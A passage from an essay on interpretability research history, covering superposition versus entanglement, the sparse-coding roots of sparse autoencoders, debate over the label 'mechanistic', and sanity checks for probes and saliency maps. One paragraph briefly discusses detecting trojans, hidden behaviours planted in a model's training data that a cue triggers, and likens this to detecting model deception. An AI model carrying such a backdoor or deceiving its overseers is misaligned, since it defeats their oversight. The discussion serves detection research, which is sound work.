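The two lines of work were not entirely separate, although this looks like independent rediscovery. Gabriel Goh, who had extended Arora and colleagues' idea to other kinds of embeddings, was an author of *Zoom In*, which in 2020 discussed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. I would therefore call *Toy Models of Superposition* an extension that credited one of its closest predecessors late. Its demonstration of superposition in trained networks and its account of when superposition appears were new. Von der Malsburg's problem and most of what van Gelder meant by superposition only resemble the idea in *Toy Models*.

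### Is polysemanticity just entanglement?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that polysemanticity and superposition were largely new names for "entanglement", which other machine learning researchers had studied since at least 2012. He thought the early articles on polysemantic neurons had barely engaged with that literature, although he found the discussion in *Toy Models of Superposition* much more thorough. A reader asked whether he could point to an older paper that made the same points with very similar experiments. Casper replied that the problem was both the missing citations and a separate line of research that caused confusion and redundant work.

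In 2012, Bengio and colleagues called for representations that disentangle the "factors of variation" in the data. Researchers often study this with simple pictures of a shape that varies in size, rotation and position. They train an autoencoder to compress each picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to be independent. They then change one factor, such as rotation, and check whether only one of the numbers changes. If several change, or if one number changes with several factors, the representation is entangled.

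Two neurons are enough to compare the terms:

| Features | Entangled? | Polysemantic neurons? | Superposition? | Can rotating the axes give each feature its own neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red, green and blue, 120 degrees apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Entanglement and polysemanticity are nearly the same property in single neurons. Superposition is different because it depends on how many features share the space. The first row, for example, has entanglement without superposition.

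The experiments also differ. Disentanglement researchers mostly train new models on data with a few known factors, such as size and rotation, that are present in every picture, whereas superposition researchers assume a huge number of features that are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the numbers inside an autoencoder have no natural axes, so disentanglement researchers have to impose some. Neurons do provide natural axes, and many neurons respond to a single clear feature, so the polysemantic ones are anomalies that need explaining. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be one reason why disentanglement is difficult.

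So Casper is right that polysemanticity is largely a new name for entanglement, and he thought the people who introduced the term knew about entanglement. Superposition is a more specific hypothesis about one cause of polysemanticity, and the disentanglement experiments didn't test it.

Sparse autoencoders face a difficulty similar to one found in older work on disentanglement: data alone may not determine a unique set of factors. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible without assumptions about the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. The random seed often mattered more than the choice of method. Paulo and Belrose later found that sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different latents.

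### Does superposition explain polysemantic neurons?

Superposition forces at least some neurons to be polysemantic, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation of polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition, that features are sparse and that the network can tolerate some errors. Rare features are therefore natural candidates, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference from other features.

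Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how far this can go in a simplified case where every feature is either on or off and the readout only has to identify which ones are on. With *d* dimensions and well-chosen directions, the readout can get every combination right if at most on the order of √*d* features are active. If it only has to get nearly all random combinations of *n* features right, the limit rises to the order of *d*/log *n*. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 100 and 700, ignoring constants that could change both numbers considerably. This shows that large-scale superposition is possible, but not that language models use it.

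There is some evidence that real networks use superposition. In the vision model InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues see this as consistent with their theory, since later layers detect more specific things, which are rarer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues claim ample evidence "in the wild", including the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. I find the autoencoder evidence less convincing, because a sparse autoencoder is built to describe activations as sparse sums of directions and will do so whether or not the network works that way.

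A polysemantic neuron on its own is also weak evidence of superposition. The two features at right angles make both neurons polysemantic even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen by accident during training. Random starting weights may slightly align two features with the same neuron, and noise or a sparsity penalty can then reinforce the overlap even when other neurons are free. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also notes this exception.

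Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger studied the same question by changing the architecture, starting weights and training of toy models until each neuron responded to a single feature. In some settings performance fell little or not at all, so polysemantic neurons had not been necessary for those models to perform well. Superposition probably explains many polysemantic neurons in a large language model, but nobody can say how many without an agreed way to count features.

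### From image patches to language models

If a network stores features in superposition, finding their directions is a problem that neuroscientists call sparse coding and computer scientists call dictionary learning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues describe this problem as relatively standard.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran the classic experiment in 1996 on small patches of nature photographs. Their loss had the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, and one of the penalties they considered was the one used in the simplest sparse autoencoders. The learned dictionary elements looked like short edges at different positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Instead of using an encoder, Olshausen and Field searched for the best strengths for each patch, which takes longer but can succeed where an encoder's single step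 fails, as in the example of red and green.

NLP researchers applied the method to word embeddings. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) turned ordinary embeddings into much longer ones that are mostly zeros. To test whether the new dimensions were meaningful, they showed people some of a dimension's top words along with one word that didn't belong. People found the intruder more easily than with the original embeddings. Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 "atoms of discourse" and described each word with at most five of them. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues introduced SPINE, which replaced the search with an encoder. SPINE was a sparse autoencoder, though smaller than later ones, and its input was a fixed embedding for each word.

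Yun and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a transformer. They learned a dictionary for BERT's activations and called its elements "transformer factors". Some factors responded to one meaning of an ambiguous word, and others to longer patterns. Olshausen was a co-author, and they already described these activations as a "linear superposition" in the paper's title. The paper appeared two years before the best-known sparse autoencoders for language models.

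*Toy Models of Superposition* provided the link to those autoencoders. In a comment published with it, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder had recovered known features almost perfectly from artificial data. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues got the method to work on language models, as did Bricken and colleagues.

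| Work | Data | Dictionary size | How the researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 192 | Comparison with cells in the visual cortex |
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word embeddings | About 10 times the original length | Finding the intruder; standard language tasks |
| Arora and colleagues, 2018 | Word embeddings with 300 dimensions | About 2,000 | Picking out a word's real meanings from a list |
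| SPINE, 2018 | Word embeddings with 300 dimensions | 1,000 | Finding the intruder; standard language tasks |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | BERT activations with 768 dimensions | One dictionary for all layers, with more than 768 elements | Top examples; edited sentences |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Activations of small Pythia models | A few times the number of dimensions | Automated descriptions; activation patching |
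| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 | Blind human ratings; automated descriptions; effects on the output |

Sparse autoencoders for language models clearly extend earlier work. Barez and colleagues write that these autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding and dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this origin by putting "dictionary learning" in their subtitle. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to transformer activations, so the 2023 work was less novel than the excitement about it might suggest.

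The tests in the last two rows did change, though. When people can find the intruder, the dimension makes sense to them, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Cunningham and colleagues patched their latents during indirect object identification and needed fewer patches to change the model's answer than with other ways of dividing up the activations. Earlier researchers could not have run that test on a fixed list of word embeddings, because there was no later computation to change.

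## Does "mechanistic" name a method or a community?

In 2024, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote online that he still didn't totally understand the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability. It seemed to him to be mainly a matter of "the authors' social network".

If he is right, we should be able to guess whether people call a paper mechanistic more reliably from its authors than from its methods. If "mechanistic" names a method, similar methods should get the label whoever uses them. Many papers can't help us choose, because both answers lead to the same prediction:

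| Who did the work, and how | If the label names a method | If the label names a community |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic community, with interventions on internals | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Mechanistic community, without interventions | Not mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| NLP community, with interventions on internals | Mechanistic | Not mechanistic |
| NLP community, without interventions | Not mechanistic | Not mechanistic |

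Only the two middle rows can help decide between the answers. The second row depends on how "mechanistic" is defined, since the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, including a plain probe. The third row is a better test because most technical definitions cover causal work on internals.

### Two routes into the same field

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that once mechanistic researchers turned to language models, they differed from NLP interpretability researchers more in culture than in methods. NLP interpretability researchers published at peer-reviewed ACL conferences and at BlackboxNLP. Many of the mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had often heard arguments that language models threaten humanity's survival, and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Since 2021, many have entered the field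 through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared the results would help others build more dangerous AI. Others wanted more contact with academics. In their timeline of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe place the first conference papers presented as mechanistic interpretability at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

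Mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, but many NLP researchers didn't know that a second community was growing there. New entrants were unlikely to notice the divide, because popular guides often began their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022.

Mechanistic interpretability also had its own funding. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, gave millions in grants for it. Student societies at many elite universities discussed it over meals, along with the risk of human extinction.

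The methods Olah's group used differed from existing ones in computer vision, but NLP researchers already used similar methods when the group moved to language models. "Mechanistic" therefore marked a new method in computer vision, but mostly a new group of people in NLP.

### What Nanda's guide counted as mechanistic

Neel Nanda's 2022 guide is the most direct evidence of how someone inside the community distinguished mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he avoided a strict technical definition and wrote instead that the field "feels distinct", pointing to its culture, research taste and standards of evidence.

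He counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the model-editing method ROME, although he traced both to the same paper by Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe call such classifications incongruent because Meng and colleagues had used patching to develop ROME.

The example shows that the label didn't depend on technique alone. It is weaker evidence that the label depended on who the authors were, because the same people wrote about both methods. One of them was Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, so Nanda applied the label to a technique he credited partly to someone from the NLP community. This case is the third row of the table, and the method correctly predicts its label.

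Purpose may explain the distinction better than either method or community. Patching helps researchers understand a model, while ROME changes which facts it outputs. In 2025 Nanda's team made a similar distinction when they described steering as "mechanistic non-interpretability". If Nanda already had this in mind in 2022, his classification was reasonable, though readers would have found it hard to apply because the guide appealed to culture and taste.

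As further evidence, Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers are using gradient-based attribution again, which seems to remove the original contrast with saliency maps. But edge attribution patching uses gradients for a different purpose, to estimate the effect of a connection inside the network, so Olah's objection that saliency maps only show which inputs mattered doesn't apply to it.

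### The complaints of 2023

Once mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, more NLP researchers read their work, and several complained in public. Besides Belinkov's criticism of representation engineering, Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Michael Saxon, who wrote of a "contingent of people studying LLMs" who don't meaningfully engage with the ACL literature. Shauli Ravfogel remarked that others had already published one result. Yoav Artzi said that a reported ability reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper. He thought the ability was "likely not new", though he granted that current language models are probably much better at it.

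The complaints continued in 2024, when Tim Davidson found it both exciting and concerning that the mechanistic community was rediscovering manifolds (curved shapes, such as the circle that weekdays form in activation space). He recommended earlier work that would let people "skip some steps".

These posts are good evidence that two groups were reading different papers. They are weaker evidence about the label, because someone can use "mechanistic" strictly for a method without knowing who invented it. The posts also come from one side, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, both have a background in NLP interpretability.

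BlackboxNLP's organisers tried to bring the groups together. Belinkov posted an invitation to submit papers, writing that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about approaches. The workshop then held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and invited mechanistic researchers to take part. Nanda conceded there that his community's new interest in peer review had not extended to the specialised NLP venues. ACL's rules on preprints had discouraged some people, and ACL has since changed them. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in slides for a late 2024 talk that members of the mechanistic community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite the outreach.

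### Is the argument circular?

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in a footnote that they count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if those authors have close ties to the ACL interpretability community. This rule makes it true by definition that mechanistic papers come from the mechanistic community, so no paper could count against that claim.

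To avoid circular reasoning, a study has to identify the authors' community without relying on what anyone calls their work. For example, it could check whether a lead author went through MATS or first published on the AI Alignment Forum, and only then check whether the paper uses the word "mechanistic". If the word appeared in 80% of papers by forum authors and 20% of papers by ACL authors who used the same methods, its use would be associated with community and not just method. If it appeared in half of each group's papers, knowing the authors' community wouldn't help predict its use.

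Saphra and Wiegreffe partly address this. They note that most of the papers they classify as mechanistic describe themselves that way or appear at mechanistic venues, but they don't say how many. They add that some of these papers' authors don't use the term for their own work and may define it more strictly. Their argument is therefore a plausible history supported by examples, but not yet a measurement. Nanda's guide is valuable because he chose the categories himself, but the ROME example supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's conclusion less than it first appears to.

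### The case for a method

The strongest argument that "mechanistic" names a method is that the word had a technical purpose from the start and people still define it by what researchers do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying the inner computations of neural networks and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms", regardless of who does the research. Their list of milestones in the field includes two studies by NLP researchers, a causal mediation analysis of GPT-2 and a causal abstraction analysis of an LSTM and a BERT model. By 2025 this work was labelled mechanistic, although neither its methods nor its authors had changed.

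Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report that mechanistic researchers answered the complaints about rediscovery by arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how a model behaves. This is a claim about method that readers can check case by case. It is fairly convincing for induction heads, because earlier studies had mostly described single heads.

The circuit programme also had its own topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it analysed how components interact, and that mechanistic researchers were particularly interested in polysemantic neurons and in how abilities develop during training. NLP researchers were more likely to use linguistics or automata theory. A reader who saw "mechanistic" in a title in 2022 could therefore guess something about the paper's content as well as who wrote it. But these were differences of emphasis, since NLP researchers had also studied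 training and sparse representations.

Some researchers still use "mechanistic" for a level of analysis. At NeurIPS in 2025, a separate workshop called CogInterp was about the cognitive processes that lie between a model's behaviour and its low-level mechanisms. Its organisers placed this subject between "behavioral evaluations and mechanistic interpretability". That contrast would make no sense if "mechanistic" meant only a group of people.

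But people may not use a word the way they define it. Barez and colleagues require causal claims, yet their survey covers probes and sparse autoencoders in depth because such methods often provide targets for later interventions. They also call causal abstraction "arguably mechanistic", though it should be one of the clearest cases of mechanistic work by their two criteria, and they largely leave it aside because it needs a different theoretical framework.

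### Why NLP researchers took up the label

Many NLP researchers adopted the label, which they would have had little reason to do if it had only marked outsiders. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this mostly by incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Some evidence supports the part of this explanation about students. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A professor who wants to recruit them has a good reason to use the same term, even for work she would have called "analysis" five years earlier. So does someone applying for a grant from a charity that funds mechanistic interpretability by name.

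According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers also used the term to signal that they were part of the conversation, because the mechanistic community accounted for much of the growth in interpretability research. This needn't be cynical, since someone who had ablated neurons since 2019 could call the work mechanistic by any of the usual technical definitions, and the label would help readers who searched for the term find it.

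Both answers are harder to defend when NLP researchers relabel old methods as "mechanistic" to reach a new audience, because the label then shows neither where the researchers came from nor a change in method.

### Who runs the workshops now?

The organisers of the mechanistic workshops have been a mixed group almost from the beginning. The panel at the first workshop, held at ICML in 2024, consisted of Saphra, Atticus Geiger, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Conmy had developed ACDC, and Geiger had worked on interchange interventions in NLP since 2020.

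The second workshop took place at NeurIPS in 2025, and its twelve organisers included Nanda, Wiegreffe, Geiger and Julius Adebayo. Adebayo is known for his tests of saliency methods and comes from the research that Olah had wanted to get away from. Membership of this committee is therefore an unreliable guide to a "mechanistic" researcher's background.

The organisers did not limit the workshop to a narrow method. In *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*, Nanda asked for work that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". The workshop's *Reminder* (2025) highlighted an "expanded scope" and welcomed any work that helps people understand models. For the third workshop, at ICML in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the field as "the study of how neural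 networks function". They reported that the NeurIPS workshop had attracted over 600 people. The 2026 posters reportedly included work with linear probes, which fits the broad technical sense of "mechanistic" but not the narrow one.

NEMI (2026), the third New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, is broader still. It lists circuits, probes and feature attribution among its topics and invites submissions on "all aspects of interpretability". The label has also returned to computer vision. Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, the field's main conference.

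BlackboxNLP, meanwhile, has kept its own vocabulary. BlackboxNLP (2026) describes its aim as interpreting and explaining NLP models, with inspiration from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. This description doesn't include the word "mechanistic", and the call for papers uses "NLP interpretability". None of BlackboxNLP's eight organisers was on the NeurIPS workshop's committee.

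But the two committees have ties. Gabriele Sarti, a BlackboxNLP organiser, presented work on human translation at NEMI in 2025. Aaron Mueller and Dana Arad, also BlackboxNLP organisers, developed the MIB benchmark for circuits with Wiegreffe and Arcuschin Moreno, among others. BlackboxNLP also now has its own Discord server.

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a similarly mixed group of authors. Barez helped organise the mechanistic workshops in 2024 and 2025, and his 26 co-authors include Saphra, Yanai Elazar, who tested whether BERT needs part-of-speech information, and Hassan Sajjad, who has studied individual neurons in NLP models since before 2020. They write that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term". They are hardly neutral, since everyone who joined the project accepted the term in its title. The 27 authors also needn't have all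 worked closely together, so a shared benchmark like MIB is probably better evidence of collaboration.

### The same methods without the label

BlackboxNLP papers allow a more direct check of the third row, at least for work at an NLP venue. Several abstracts in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 describe studies that use mechanistic methods.

One of them examines how Gemma 2, a Google language model, completes phrases that begin with "with". After "He hit the man with the", the next word could be an instrument ("hammer") or an attribute of the man ("hat"). The researchers projected activations into the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, to find attention heads that favour instruments. By scaling the output of a single head's value vector, they reduced instruments to 33% of continuations and raised attributes to 36%. The work meets both of Barez and colleagues' criteria because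 it studies internals and intervenes on them. The abstract mentions "internal mechanisms" but not mechanistic interpretability.

PrivacyScalpel combines probes, a sparse autoencoder, ablation and steering to stop models from revealing private email addresses, and it reduced leakage from 5.15% to zero. Its abstract refers only to "LLM interpretability". By contrast, the abstract of a study that trains models to pay attention to the right labels uses the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a field whose findings the training method could use.

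A handful of abstracts can't settle the question, because authors may use the term later in a paper and have less need to announce their approach at an interpretability workshop. Still, the examples fit a looser version of the community answer. By 2025, authors' backgrounds and methods were poor guides to whether they used the label. Their audience may have been a better guide, since almost any interpretability method could count as mechanistic at a workshop with that name, while the same method could be presented without the label at BlackboxNLP.

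### What publication counts can show

To measure the divide properly, one would need to know who cites whom and who writes with whom. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue from history and examples, and they don't provide such an analysis. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do have numbers, but these count how often a label appears:

| Search term in Web of Science | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
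| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The second term grew faster, from a tiny base, and in 2024 it was still about 85 times rarer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that academics had not broadly adopted "mechanistic", which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's heading "We are all mechanistic now". Both may be right, because Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing about researchers who study language models, while the database covers all of science.

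The counts also don't separate a method from a community. A search for the phrase finds some papers about mechanisms in medicine or biology that have nothing to do with neural networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest that many researchers working on related topics may not know the name. If so, their work is mechanistic by the method-based definition, but they don't belong to the community that uses the word. A citation study that selected its papers by searching for "mechanistic interpretability" would miss them too.

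## What has the separation between the communities cost?

In a series of forum posts in 2023, Stephen Casper argued that AI safety researchers had isolated themselves from other interpretability research and were repeating some of its work as a result. A survey he had co-written a year earlier covered over 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks. Only 1 of its 21 subsections was about circuits, arguably the most influential topic among safety researchers, and only 4 consisted largely of work from the safety community.

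This count shows the community had concentrated on a small part of the field. It can't show duplication, because people who specialise in circuits aren't repeating the work in the other 20 subsections. Casper's remarks about the community's habits are more telling. He had often heard people in AI safety advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading much of the literature. He had also heard them use "traditional interpretability" as an uncomplimentary term for other people's work.

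Besides polysemanticity and contrast-consistent search, Casper gave two broader examples. To explain a network with a circuit, researchers have to think of an algorithm the network might implement and then test it. Casper compared the first step to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program that meets a specification or reproduces given examples. Program synthesis is notoriously hard to scale, and he thought mechanistic researchers had avoided this by choosing tasks so simple that a person could guess the algorithm. His other example was trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data, and that a particular cue triggers. He considered finding trojans almost the same technical problem as finding deception, though he granted that many safety researchers already knew this.

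Readers objected to both examples. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the overlap with program synthesis. Another replied that deception is fuzzier than a trojan, since it depends on how a model reasons and needn't produce wildly different behaviour. These objections seem right. Researchers who overlook resemblances like these may miss useful methods, but they haven't repeated anyone's experiment.

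### Is it bad to have two names for one idea?

Some readers questioned whether duplication was a problem. One argued that when two groups work on the same idea under different names, each sees it slightly differently, and the names help keep those perspectives distinct. Casper answered that the different terms had confused and limited him, and that isolation usually does harm. He added that disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for making networks easier to interpret, while the safety community's work on the same problem had not.

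Another reader defended reinvention, arguing that a new description of an old idea can reveal consequences that people who already knew the idea had missed. The reader added that people who work out a method for themselves also learn how to find methods. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but saw no evidence that it had been in these cases.

The first reader then distinguished plurality from isolation. Any healthy field, the reader argued, has several groups with their own vocabularies. This becomes a problem when a group has its own vocabulary because it doesn't talk to anyone else, and wastes effort as a result. Most of Casper's evidence was consistent with either plurality or isolation. As proof of waste, the reader wanted a specific result that had been presented as new but was already in an earlier paper. General complaints weren't enough, because academics often complain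 that others haven't cited their favourite work, and with hindsight one can find a predecessor for almost anything. Casper had named no such result in his reply about superposition.

It is fair to ask for such a result before accusing anyone of duplication, but separation can do harm in other ways. A group that hasn't heard of an old warning can spend years on a method with a known weakness without repeating any experiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe think something like this happened, and write that mechanistic researchers are repeating old debates about correlation and causation, and about how flexible a mapping from activations to concepts may be. One can check this by comparing warnings about older methods with later warnings about mechanistic ones.

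### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should soon look different, and maps made from plain gradients did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

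After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map of a bird photograph still showed a recognisable bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who only looked at the maps might not have noticed anything wrong.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so the networks could only memorise them. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. On a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still gave most of the digit positive scores.

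The results of such tests depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients.

NLP researchers had a similar problem with probes. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Probes are trained too, so a probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. For parts of speech, a control task gives every word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A language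 model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on such a control task and about 94.3% on real parts of speech, a selectivity of 19.8 percentage points. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that activations that identify a word already contain enough information to look up its random label. A high control-task score is therefore partly due to the activations, not just the probe.

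In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained model new random noise for every token, so the same word gave the model a different input each time. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted which words activate its latent.

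In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. One latent from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, but it has only found a word, and a network doesn't need any training to keep words apart. If an activation is a sum of a few features, with strengths *z* and directions *D*, then multiplying by random weights *W* gives:

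*W* · (*D* · *z*) = (*W* · *D*) · *z*

Only the directions change, not the strengths, so an autoencoder can still find the directions. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make activations sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing the model has learned. In the later layers of trained models, some latents responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which didn't happen in random networks. The standard scores missed this difference.

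Heap and colleagues learned the idea of testing on a random network from explainable AI, citing Adebayo and colleagues, so they applied a known control to a new method rather than rediscovering it. But they apparently did not draw on NLP research. They cite neither Hewitt and Liang nor the studies of random embeddings, which are closer to their own experiment because they also concern language.

Mechanistic researchers were aware of the danger before 2025. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared a trained transformer with a random one, and their scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrows in bigger models, which nobody could have learned from the older literature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) echoes the title of Adebayo and colleagues' paper and cites their work.

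Some researchers who work on activation patching have since adopted Hewitt and Liang's control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To rule this out, the researchers also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper credits Hewitt and Liang, and the survey by Barez and colleagues has a subsection on control tasks.

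Casper raised a related problem for circuits. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues got networks with random weights to perform a task just by removing the weights that hurt performance. A search for a subgraph that performs a task might likewise create the ability by removing parts of the network. A reader asked why such a subnetwork shouldn't generalise to new inputs. Casper replied that it might, but that its performance in isolation doesn't show what it does inside the full network.

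### Decodable but not used

Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a method called amnesic probing to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict part of speech from BERT's activations, erased the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this until linear classifiers could do no better than guessing. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Erasing many directions does damage regardless of what they represent, so as a control they also erased the same number of random directions.

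A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the information the probe detected. For example, a probe was about 85% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information.

Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that sparse autoencoders share this weakness with probes, and that calls to validate latents with interventions resemble earlier efforts to validate probes.

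In 2025, two groups tested whether latents are more useful than simpler tools. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that measures how well different methods detect and steer hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2 models. The simplest method that detected concepts well used the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. Its average AUROC was about 0.94, compared with 0.70 for latents chosen because their descriptions matched the concept. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latents instead, the score rose to about 0.92, so many of the descriptions must have been misleading. In the steering tests, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 out of 2, compared with 0.24 for the difference in averages and 0.17 for latents.

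Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes on latents did best on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary probes and picking the best probe for each dataset did not consistently improve results. Neel Nanda was a co-author, so this criticism came from inside the mechanistic community.

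Neither experiment repeats amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues wanted to know what a model uses, whereas the later groups compared tools. Both later groups included ordinary probes in their comparisons, so they knew the older method.

The timing is still a reasonable argument for Casper's side. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 works from 2024 alone that followed up on Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoders. Probes were already a standard tool in NLP, and a systematic comparison of autoencoders with probes in 2023 might have led some of these researchers to work on something else. But separation is only one possible reason for the delay. Many people hoped autoencoders would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, and a comparison on known concepts can't test that.

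### Two kinds of illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron. Within one collection of texts, these sentences often had something obvious in common, but in another collection, the same neuron's top sentences could suggest a completely different concept. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons. They recommended testing every interpretation on several collections, because each covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. This advice applies equally to the labels of latents.

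Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a different problem, which arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John in the sentence and −1 if John comes first, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on normal sentences, though later layers would react if it changed. Now patch the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a run with Mary first, (1, 0), into a run with John first, (−1, 0). The projections are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching adds 1.41 times the direction:

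(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The second number is now 1 and the output changes. In normal runs neither number affects the output in this way, so the change is not good evidence that the model uses this direction to keep track of the order of the names. Patching both numbers would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small during indirect object identification. Patching it reduced the gap between the two names' logits by about 47%, but by only about 14% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers.

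Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so nearly every direction among the neurons has a part that later layers ignore. Having such a part can't by itself make an explanation wrong. The drop from 47% to 14% is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that most of this effect depended on the ignored part.

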